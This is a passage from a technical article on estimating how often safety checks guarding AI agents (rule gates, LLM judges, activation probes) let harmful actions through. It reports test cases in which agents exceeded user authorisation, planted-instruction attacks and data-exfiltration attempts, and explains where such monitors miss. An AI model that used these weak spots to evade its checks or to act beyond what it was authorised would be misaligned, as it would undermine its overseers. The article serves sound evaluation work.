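# Statistical assurance for deterministic and stochastic safety checks

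## Safety checks, misses and where the randomness comes from

A safety check inspects an input to a system, or an action the system is about to take, and either blocks it as unsafe or lets it through. Some checks are lists of written rules. Others are trained models, some of which do not always give the same answer for the same input or action. How far a check can be trusted depends largely on how often it lets something harmful through, and the statistical analysis of that rate depends on whether the check's answers are repeatable.

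Operators now use both kinds of check on AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a database record, and ordinary software carries them out. A single bad action can delete a company's live database or publish a password, so operators check actions before they run. In a common setup, each proposed action goes first through a set of written rules and then to another language model, the judge, which returns a verdict.

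Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured an arrangement of this kind on 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. The rule layer has 174 rules, each a regular expression, which is a pattern that the text of an action either matches or does not. The judges were general-purpose chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In statistical terms, the rule layer is a deterministic gate because it always returns the same verdict for the same input and starting state. Each judge is a stochastic detector because its verdict on the same input can differ from run to run.

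### What counts as a miss

A miss is a harmful input or action that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it stops. Of the 560 actions labeled "block", Yang's rule layer missed 13.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the judges, missed 10.5%. Describing a check requires both error counts. Of the three Anthropic judges, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped the fewest harmless actions (4 of 379) but missed the most harmful ones (95 of 560).

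Yang's checks could answer "review", which hands the action to a human, so the miss rate depends on whether that answer counts as letting the action through. The judge recorded as GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if somebody is there to catch those 47, and 9.8% if nobody is.

Whether a verdict is right depends on the specification, which states what the check should stop and what it should allow. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave LLM judges the same records of agent behaviour under a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and nearly all of these went from unsafe under the strict version to safe under the lenient one, as they should when a policy is loosened. The same "safe" verdict can therefore be a miss under the strict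 policy and correct under the lenient one, so a miss rate is meaningful only relative to a specification.

A fault is a defect in the check or its specification that makes the check give the wrong verdict every time on some set of inputs. For example, a rule that looks for the text of a delete command will miss every command encoded in a form that doesn't contain that text. A specification that omits cloud credentials also has a fault, even if each rule does what its author intended.

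### The pass probability and the miss rate

Engineers call each occasion on which a check has to act a demand. The operational profile lists the probabilities of different demands. Yang's 560 harmful actions came from three collections, and the same rule layer missed 6.2%, 6.1% and 52.9% of them. The 52.9% collection covers cloud identity, networks and software supply chains, which the default rules do not target. The overall miss rate of 13.4% is an average in which that collection supplies 87 of the 560 actions. If an agent worked mainly on cloud systems, so that half of its harmful proposals resembled the 52.9% collection and half the 6.1% one, the same rule layer would miss about 30% of them.

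To keep the check and the profile apart, write m(x) for the pass probability: the chance that the check lets the particular harmful input x through on one run. Write p(x) for the probability that a harmful demand is x. The miss rate M is then the average of m(x) over harmful inputs, weighted by the profile:

M = Σ p(x) · m(x)

For a stochastic detector, m(x) can take any value from 0 to 1. A deterministic gate either stops x on every run or lets it through on every run, so m(x) is either 0 or 1, and M is the share of harmful demands that fall in the gate's faults.

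In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin gives the classical explanation of how a deterministic program can have a probability of failure. He treats the program and its specification as functions from inputs to outputs. The program succeeds on an input where the two agree and fails where they differ. The urn holds one ball for each run of the program, labelled with the input and coloured white for success or black for failure. Drawing balls at random with replacement gives a black ball with a fixed probability. Each ball's colour is fixed, so the only randomness is in which ball is drawn, and that depends on how often each input occurs in use. Software engineers agree on the arithmetic but have long disputed whether this probability should be called a failure rate of the program.

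### Two checks that each miss 5%

Because M is an average, very different checks can have the same M. Suppose check A has m(x) = 0.05 for every harmful input, while check B has m(x) = 1 on 5% of harmful inputs, weighted by the profile, and m(x) = 0 on the rest. Both checks have M = 5%.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| One random harmful input, tried once: it passes | 5% | 5% |
| One random harmful input, tried ten times: it passes at least once | 40% | 5% |
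| Ten independently drawn harmful inputs, one try each: at least one passes | 40% | 40% |
| An input that has passed once passes again | 5% | 100% |
| Two runs on the same harmful input disagree | 9.5% | 0% |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95^10. At check A, every try has a fresh 5% chance of getting through, whether the input is new or old, so the probability that the same input gets through at least once in a hundred tries is above 99%. Repeating an input at check B doesn't help, because the input either lies in a fault or does not. But anyone who finds an input that passes B can reuse it as often as they like, whereas an input that has passed A once still has only a 5% chance on the next try.

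A tester who runs each sample input once cannot tell A from B, however large the sample. Two runs per input can begin to tell them apart, because two independent runs disagree on an input with probability 2·m(x)·(1 − m(x)), which is 9.5% for every input at A and zero for every input at B. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "repeated-trial reliability" for whether a fixed judge returns the same verdict on identical material across runs.

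Real judges lie between the two, mostly nearer to B. Weng and colleagues ran the same prompt three times per item and measured how often pairs of runs disagreed. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the largest of the five models was among the least consistent. These figures cover safe and unsafe items together, and the sample had a far higher share of disputed cases than the benchmark it came from, so they may not hold for ordinary traffic.

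*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) shows that a minority of items account for all the flipped verdicts. Ayyagari tested judges that pick the better of two answers, rather than give safety verdicts, and ran each item ten times. On one benchmark, 4.9% of verdicts from his main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped. Among the items where the verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the verdict changed on roughly one item in eight.

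In a safety check with that pattern and M = 5%, 88% of harmful inputs never pass and the other 12% pass about 42% of the time. Trying one random harmful input ten times then succeeds at least once with a probability of about 12%, compared with 5% for B and 40% for A. If the runs are independent, every check with a 5% miss rate falls between 5% and 40%, because B concentrates its misses as much as possible and A spreads them as evenly as possible.

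The rate at which outcomes change on a rerun also depends on how contested the items are. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of prompt-level outcomes changed when an evaluation was rerun unchanged. That figure comes from a single pair of models, chosen because their published comparison was close to even. The paper also cautions that the rate for a judge that classifies responses as safe or unsafe would need to be measured separately.

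### Four sources of uncertainty

Someone who reports that a judge misses 10.5% of harmful actions can be off for several unrelated reasons, and each has its own remedy.

The function m(x) describes the part of the randomness that comes from the check itself. Running the check repeatedly on the same input reveals this variation, which is zero for a deterministic gate.

The choice of inputs also adds randomness, because a different sample of harmful actions would have given a different percentage even with a deterministic check. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a judge graded the same saved answers five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 98.67% of them. But when the tested models answered the same prompts a second time, one model went from 3 percentage points more unsafe answers than the baseline to 5.5 points fewer. Regrading the saved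 answers would not have revealed this change. Ayyagari likewise attributes the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks on his leaderboards mainly to the limited sample of prompts, and that uncertainty would remain even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

Labels can also be wrong. An independent annotator relabelled the 224 source cases of Yang's cloud collection without seeing the original labels, and disagreed with 31 of them. Yang discarded those 31 cases, so the remaining labels are more reliable, but the remaining cases are probably easier. Ladkin illustrates the problem of unreliable labels with a blind man who draws balls from the urn and calls out colours at random. The calls have perfectly regular statistics but carry no information about the balls. Ladkin assumes in his mathematics that whoever records the outcomes notices every failure, and he remarks that in practice people overlook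 some.

The remaining source of uncertainty is the assessor's ignorance. Check B either lets a given input through or it doesn't, so its 5% miss rate is fixed once the operational profile is settled. An assessor who hasn't found the faults may be unsure of that rate, but the rate itself isn't random. Reading the check's rules can remove this uncertainty without any testing. Uncertainty about the operational profile is harder to reduce because nobody knows what an agent will propose next year. The usual confidence interval accounts for the random selection of inputs and, if each input gets a fresh run, the check's own variation. It doesn't account for wrong labels or a wrong profile.

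### A language model at temperature zero

The definitions so far rely on being able to tell a deterministic gate from a stochastic detector, which is difficult for a language model with its randomness switched off.

Such a model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which a procedure called the decoder uses to pick the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that even ordinary sampling is repeatable in principle, because the output is fully determined by the model's weights, its context, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the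 pseudo-random number generator. Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so it doesn't even need the generator's state to be fixed. Yet Ayyagari's judges and those of Weng and colleagues, all run at temperature zero, still gave inconsistent results.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives the most careful explanation of the randomness. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The company's engineers found that when a typical language model computes its scores, no step depends on which of the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which those processors finish. When the company's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication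 a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

They attribute the variation to how the server groups requests. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and its low-level routines use an order of addition suited to the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same question therefore gets very slightly different token scores at a busy moment, and where the two best tokens nearly tie, the server can pick the other one. Every later token then builds on a different text. The server as a whole is deterministic, since an identical set of requests would give identical answers. But a single user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so for that user the answer varies by chance.

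How much it varies depends on the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% in a common low-precision number format, and reasoning models diverged on practically every problem within about the first hundred tokens. A judge that writes out long reasoning before its verdict can diverge at many points, though most divergences will not change the verdict.

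Routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size remove this source of variation but run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its serving software, compared with 61.5% for the first version from Thinking Machines Lab. Answers can still change when the model moves to another type of GPU. Few people who use language models as judges seem aware of the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists such judging among the practices that still rely on greedy decoding for reproducibility.

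So a temperature-zero judge is a stochastic detector on a shared commercial server, but the same weights give exactly repeatable answers on one type of GPU with batch-invariant routines and frozen software. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes of the flips he counted, but if server load is one of them, ten reruns within a quiet hour may take place under nearly the same conditions and make a judge look steadier than it is over a week.

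### A frozen classifier with unsteady inputs

A fixed learned classifier is a trained model with frozen weights and a fixed threshold. Like a rule, it gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can tell by inspecting it which inputs it will get wrong. One example is the activation probe, a small classifier that checks a language model's internal numbers for signs of, say, deception or misuse.

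Those internal numbers shift with batch size and rounding, so a probe's verdicts can change too. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models under one configuration and evaluated them under others. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. None changed in 201,960 evaluations that used 32-bit numbers and varied only the batch size. When the probes read the model's output as it was being written, 2.8% of verdicts changed. Khatri traced the rise to runs whose texts had diverged, where 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the runs had produced the same tokens.

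The probe's verdicts changed because the text changed; on the same text, they were almost perfectly repeatable. For a prompt that arrives from outside, m(x) is therefore 0 or 1, except for a few inputs that score within rounding error of the threshold. For a monitor of generated text, the variation comes from which text is sampled. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, so the percentages may differ for harmful content, but the same method can separate the two effects. The method requires comparing verdicts one by one, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the overall accuracy, whose change understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

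### A rule gate with hidden state

Written rules can look random too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built gates for an airline's customer-service agent. Each gate's decision depends only on the name of the tool the agent wants to use, the arguments of the call, and the current state of the database. One gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments permit it. Another blocks changes to any record the agent has not yet read in the current session. An identical call can therefore be blocked at one time and allowed later if the state has changed.

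Ladkin still counts such a program as deterministic on two conditions. Every elementary step must have an unambiguous effect, so that the memory after the step is a function of the memory before it, and the program must always start from the same defined initial state. He adds that if a program computes on memory left over from earlier runs, its probability of success is not guaranteed to stay constant between trials. The airline gates break the second condition if x is the call alone, but meet it if x also includes the database and the session history. With that wider x, m(x) is 0 or 1 again, and the variation moves into the operational profile, which must then include how often each call meets each state of the database.

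If an airline gate's own code crashes, the system allows the call. Reddy and colleagues chose this behaviour so that broken gates would not block legitimate work. If a crash ever depended on something like a slow database connection, the system would occasionally allow a harmful call that the rule forbids. An assessor could overlook this because the written rule would not show it. A gate can also be repeatable and still be wrong. One gate in the suite had a precision of 5%, meaning that only about one in twenty of its rejections was correct.

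The sensible limit for x is what the operator can fix or at least record. This includes a database state or a rule file, but not the momentary load on a commercial server. Widening x further can remove all randomness, even for a language model, if the input includes the random seed, the GPU type and every other user's request. But nobody can know most of those quantities at the moment of use, so the wider input doesn't help someone who has to predict the judge's verdicts. Ladkin also allows for the randomness that remains. If a program contains an operation with several possible outcomes, its output on one input is a distribution. For a safety check, m(x) is the probability of "let through" in that distribution.

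Test records should include the check's configuration, but the model named in a settings file may not be the one that answers. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge for 112 batches of about ten actions each. Per-call records showed that the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the batches, and in 36 of those, nothing else revealed the switch. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection and 32% in the runtime's own benchmark. A single miss rate for that judge would therefore average the miss rates of two models, in proportions that change with the kind of action tested.

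## Estimating a miss rate from labelled samples

The miss rate M is an average over inputs that mostly haven't arrived yet, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample. The tester first writes down what counts as harmful, then draws inputs from the operational profile, labels each one harmful or harmless, and runs the check on them. The estimate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful inputs in the sample. Whoever labels the inputs should not see the check's verdicts, because knowing that the check passed an input can easily lead them to label it harmless.

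Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of this kind on a commercial check. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a language model approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. A quick yes-or-no filter runs first, and a slower stage re-examines whatever it flags. The check stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic's own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

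Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they aren't a random sample from the operational profile. A harmful action that nobody noticed could not enter the set, and people overlook many harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused the one clearly dangerous command that each saw among their permission prompts. Anthropic's own staff may be more attentive, but the 52 cases probably still overrepresent harm that a person can spot.

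### Why accuracy hides misses

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a check flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, the error rates that Anthropic measured. Its accuracy is 99.58%. Its accuracy would be 99.60% if it missed nothing and 99.50% if it missed every harmful action. A check that lets everything through has a higher accuracy than any of these, at 99.9%.

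The miss rate has to be calculated from harmful inputs alone, because harmless inputs would otherwise dominate the result. Its precision therefore depends on the number of harmful inputs in the sample. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary calls give a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate but don't make the 17% miss rate any more precise.

### Binomial intervals

Suppose a tester draws n harmful inputs independently from the profile and runs the check once on each. Each run then has the same probability M of a miss, because the tester doesn't know in advance which input will come up. The number of misses K follows the binomial distribution:

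P(K = k) = C(n, k) · M^k · (1 − M)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n inputs are the misses. The natural estimate of M is k/n, and a confidence interval around it gives the range of values of M that fit the data. In the long run, 95% of the 95% intervals computed this way contain the true M.

The textbook interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) with p = k/n. It assumes that the binomial distribution is approximately normal, which fails in small samples. If the sample contains no misses, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the check never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at n = 100.

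The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the value of M at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which k or more misses would. It contains the true M at least 95% of the time whatever M is, and usually more often, so it is somewhat wide. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate M instead of from the estimate. It contains every M for which |p − M| ≤ 1.96 · √(M(1 − M)/n), and solving that for M gives

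(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one over the exact interval because the exact interval is wider. The difference is small at most sample sizes. The table gives all three intervals for samples of 52 and for Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions in Yang's test.

| Misses | Textbook interval | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson |
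|---|---|---|---|
| 59 of 560 | 8.0% to 13.1% | 8.1% to 13.4% | 8.3% to 13.4% |
| 9 of 52 | 7.0% to 27.6% | 8.2% to 30.3% | 9.4% to 29.7% |
| 0 of 52 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.8% | 0% to 6.9% |

If we only need an upper limit on M, we can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side. For 59 misses out of 560, the exact 95% upper confidence bound is 12.9%. If the 17 harmful actions that Haiku sent to human review also count as misses, it missed 76 of 560, or 13.6%, which is outside the interval for 59 misses.

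Anthropic gives the 17% without a count, but nine is the only whole number of misses in 52 that fits, so the middle row is probably its result. The true miss rate on actions like these could therefore be one in twelve or three in ten. The figure for the quick filter alone, 6.6%, matches no whole number of misses in 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). It may be an average over several runs, and if so, the 17% may be too.

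Anthropic's larger samples give narrower intervals, but the harm in them is less realistic. The 5.7% miss rate on synthetic cases has a Wilson interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode was given the same dangerous commands and let 116 of 1,053 through (11.0%, with an interval of 9.3% to 13.1%). The lower rate isn't evidence of an improvement on 17%, because those commands were designed to be obviously dangerous. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

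### When the sample contains no misses

If the check misses nothing in n harmful inputs, the estimate is 0% and only the upper bound is of interest. A check with miss rate M gets through n independent inputs without a miss with probability (1 − M)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the M at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − M)^n = 0.05, so M = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small M, ln(1 − M) is close to −M, so M is roughly −ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −2.996, the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99%.

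Turned round, the formula gives the number of harmful inputs that a tester needs, all without a miss, before claiming a given miss rate:

| Claim | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| M below 10% | 29 | 44 |
| M below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| M below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Claiming a miss rate ten times lower requires ten times as many harmful inputs, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

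A tester who wants to claim a miss rate below 1% and is prepared to accept one miss needs to plan for 473 inputs from the start. Starting with 299 and extending to 473 only if a miss turns up gives the check two chances to pass. A check with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time, although the stated confidence level allows only 5%.

### More items or more runs per item

Testers can run a stochastic detector several times on each harmful input, and an extra run costs far less than obtaining another labelled input. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends choosing the numbers of items and trials to balance statistical power against the budget. It gives no formula for doing so, and it doesn't cover tests of safeguards.

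Suppose a tester draws n independent harmful inputs and makes r independent runs on each. Given the input x, the share of misses in its r runs has mean m(x) and variance m(x)(1 − m(x))/r. The total variance of a quantity is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance, and averaging over n inputs divides both by n. So the variance of the estimated miss rate is

(Var[m(x)] + E[m(x)(1 − m(x))]/r) / n

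Only the variance from the check's own randomness shrinks as r increases. At r = 1, the two terms in the numerator add up to M(1 − M) for every check, so the binomial intervals work for both deterministic gates and stochastic detectors.

Check A from the previous section passes every harmful input 5% of the time, so Var[m(x)] is zero and E[m(x)(1 − m(x))] is 0.0475. Check B always passes a fixed 5% of harmful inputs, so the two values change places. Their standard errors, in percentage points, are:

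| | 100 items, 1 run each | 100 items, 10 runs each | 1,000 items, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Check B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Running check A ten times per item gives as much information about its miss rate as running it once on ten times as many items, whereas repeat runs of check B add no information. For a fixed total number of runs, using new items is never worse than repeating runs on the same ones.

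The disagreement rate between repeated runs shows where a real judge falls between these extremes, because it equals twice E[m(x)(1 − m(x))]. Weng and colleagues found a rate of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku were equally consistent on Yang's harmful actions, its randomness would account for about 4% of the variance, and even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval around its 10.5% miss rate by only about 2%. This is a rough guide because the two studies used different prompts and items.

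In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for language models that solve programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems at a low temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

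However, Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which the variance of model outputs can exceed the variance from sampling the data. By the formula, this happens when many inputs have an m(x) well away from 0 and 1. The judge sketched in the previous section, which never passes 88% of harmful inputs and passes the other 12% about 42% of the time, is an example, and unlimited reruns would narrow its interval by 38%. It is therefore worth estimating both variances before spending the budget. Zhou and colleagues advise a pilot with two or three runs per item, which is enough for a rough estimate.

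If a labelled item costs c_item and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs per item is

r* = √( (E[m(x)(1 − m(x))] / Var[m(x)]) · (c_item / c_run) )

On the programming benchmark, repeated runs became worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A harmful action that an expert has to find and label can easily cost hundreds of times as much as a run, so the formula will often give several runs per action. The gain may still be tiny, because no value of r can remove Var[m(x)].

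The case for repeated runs is stronger when the operator plans to let several runs vote. The average M doesn't determine how often a majority will be wrong, because some harmful inputs may fool nearly every run. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had six runs of a checker vote on the answers of a chatbot that was guarding a password. Using the average approval rate of unsafe answers, they predicted that 2.2% of the accepted answers would be unsafe. Using a separate approval rate for each answer, they predicted 4.2%. The observed rate was 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%, with a Wilson interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. On a mathematics problem, the simple average did slightly better, predicting 15.5% against 17.2% when the observed rate was 15.6%.

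#### Repeated runs without a miss

Counting repeated runs as separate items is a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated by treating all five runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems.

For example, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.42%. But a check like B has a 1 − M chance of getting through all ten runs of a scenario without a miss, which is the highest chance possible for a given M. The bound that holds for every kind of check is therefore the one for 72 items, 4.1%. An attack had to get past the agent's model as well as the check, and with the check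 off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging for the whole system but provides very little information about the check's own miss rate.

#### Temperature, and which inputs the claim covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the judge's temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation, unless the judge will also run at that temperature in use. If a judge's m(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var[m(x)] is 1/12 and E[m(x)(1 − m(x))] is 1/6. At temperature zero, ideally, every m(x) rounds to 0 or 1, so Var[m(x)] becomes 1/4. The total variance for a single run is the same as before, but reruns can no longer reduce any of it. The rounding can also change M. If the judge gives its verdict in a single token, as the quick filter in Claude Code does, Miller suggests reading off the probability of that token instead, which gives m(x) directly,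 without reruns.

The formula also assumes that the tester cares about inputs beyond the sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) present a statistical model for such evaluations in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, separates accuracy on the fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, Var[m(x)] drops out and only the check's randomness is left. A deterministic gate then has no sampling error. Yang's rule layer missed 75 of these 560 actions and would miss the same 75 if the test were repeated. A tester who wants to estimate its miss rate on other actions needs the wider interval.

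### When harmful inputs are rare

The sample-size table counts harmful inputs. If one action in a thousand is harmful, finding 299 harmful actions in ordinary traffic means labelling about 299,000 actions. The check can reduce this work, because many of the harmful actions are already among those it stopped. The missed ones are all among the actions it passed, so the tester labels a random sample of those. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents in huge collections do the same with the documents the software discarded, and call it an elusion test.

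Suppose a check screens 100,000 actions in a month and stops 500, and reviewers find that 300 of those were harmful. They then label 2,000 of the 99,500 passed actions and find two harmful ones. That is 0.1%, which suggests about 100 harmful actions among all those that passed. The miss rate is therefore about 100 out of 400, or 25%, which a reader could not tell from a true report that only 0.1% of passed actions were harmful.

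The estimate is also very rough. The exact interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, so there could be 12 to 359 missed actions and a miss rate of 4% to 54%. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful actions in their 2,000, the 95% upper bound would have been 149 misses, a miss rate of 33%.

Stratified sampling splits the passed actions into groups by how likely the tester thinks they are to be harmful, then samples each group separately. Suppose 1,500 of the passed actions touch credentials, delete data or send something outside, and the other 98,000 don't. Reviewers label 1,000 from each group, so each harmful action found in the suspicious group represents 1.5 actions, and each one found in the ordinary group represents 98. If they find 60 in the suspicious group and none in the ordinary group, the estimate is 90 missed actions out of 390 harmful ones, a miss rate of 23%.

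If the pile contained 90 harmful actions in the suspicious group and 10 in the other, the standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 70 with simple random sampling to about 32. The guarantee doesn't improve, though, because finding nothing in 1,000 ordinary actions is still consistent with as many as 293 misses among the 98,000. Finding one harmful action in that sample would have more than doubled the estimate. A tester who wants a firm upper bound has to label many ordinary-looking actions.

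Weights also adapt an existing test to a different operational profile. If group h has weight w_h in the profile and a measured miss rate p_h from n_h harmful items, the estimate is Σ w_h · p_h, and its variance is Σ w_h² · p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h. The previous section's estimate of about 30% for Yang's rule layer, on an agent that does half its work on cloud systems, uses this weighting. With 46 misses in 87 cloud actions and 21 in 344 other actions, its margin is plus or minus 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unweighted rate. The margin is wider because the 87 cloud actions carry half the weight, so most of the 560 actions contribute little to the estimate's precision.

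### Items that are not independent

Test sets often contain groups of related items. A team that needs a thousand attacks may write twenty and have a language model produce fifty variants of each. A check that misses one variant will probably miss the others in its group, so a thousand such items provide much less information about the miss rate than a thousand unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the items were independent. It equals 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where v is the number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss on school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of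 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation was about 0.74, so the 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The correlation ρ can be much weaker. On a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical value below 0.04, and a task's project mattered far less. For questions that share a reading passage, Miller found true standard errors up to three times as large as the naive ones. These studies include no similar figure for harmful actions, so a tester has to estimate ρ from their own test set.

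The usual remedy is to treat the family as the unit, either by using a standard error that accounts for correlation within families or by resampling whole families. Both methods need many families. With ten templates, Qiu's resampled intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, and with a single family there is nothing to resample. Qiu restored coverage to between 93% and 98% by taking ρ from earlier data on other families and widening the ordinary interval to match.

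When a test finds no misses, the cautious sample size is the number of families of related items. For example, if 299 items with no misses come from 30 independently drawn attack templates of roughly equal size, they support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1% only if variants of the same template behave independently. If all variants of a template pass or fail together, the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

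Putting several items into one call can also make their verdicts depend on one another. Yang's three Anthropic judges received about ten actions per call. Yang had each one rejudge 100 actions one at a time, and the verdicts were stable, so the grouping probably did little harm in this case.

### Thresholds and prompts chosen on the test data

Many detectors score each item and block those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. If the tester uses the same harmful items to choose the threshold and to measure the miss rate, the measured rate is biased low. Suppose the tester sets the threshold just low enough to catch all 52 harmful items in a sample. The measured miss rate is 0%, but the expected miss rate on new harmful items is 1 in 53, or 1.9%.

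If the tester decides in advance how many misses to tolerate and moves only one threshold on a continuous score, the exact upper confidence bound for that number of misses is still correct. For zero misses in 52 items, the bound is 5.6% at 95% confidence.

That protection disappears when the tester compares many versions of a check and keeps the best. For example, a tester might try 20 prompts for a judge on 100 harmful items, where each prompt has a true miss rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will miss about 5 items on average. There is a 38% chance that at least one prompt will have a 95% upper bound below 10%, which would be wrong because its true miss rate is 10%. Prompts for the same model share many of their errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but no standard interval accounts for it.

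Anthropic used the same 52 real cases to tune the quick filter of auto mode and to decide which parts of the conversation the check should see. The 17% miss rate may therefore be somewhat optimistic, and the interval of 8.2% to 30.3% doesn't account for this bias. Two of the three collections used to test Yang's rule layer had also been used to develop it. Its developers tuned the rules on one collection and wrote another themselves, adding a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The cloud collection wasn't used to write the default rules, which probably helps to explain the layer's much higher miss rate there, though the cloud actions also belong to a different field.

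The remedy is to keep a second set of items that nobody uses for any decision about the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past auto mode and kept another set back. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on the attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic's main reported figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines both sets and so includes attacks its engineers had studied. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, these changes would bring it to about 8%.

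## When a measured miss rate misleads

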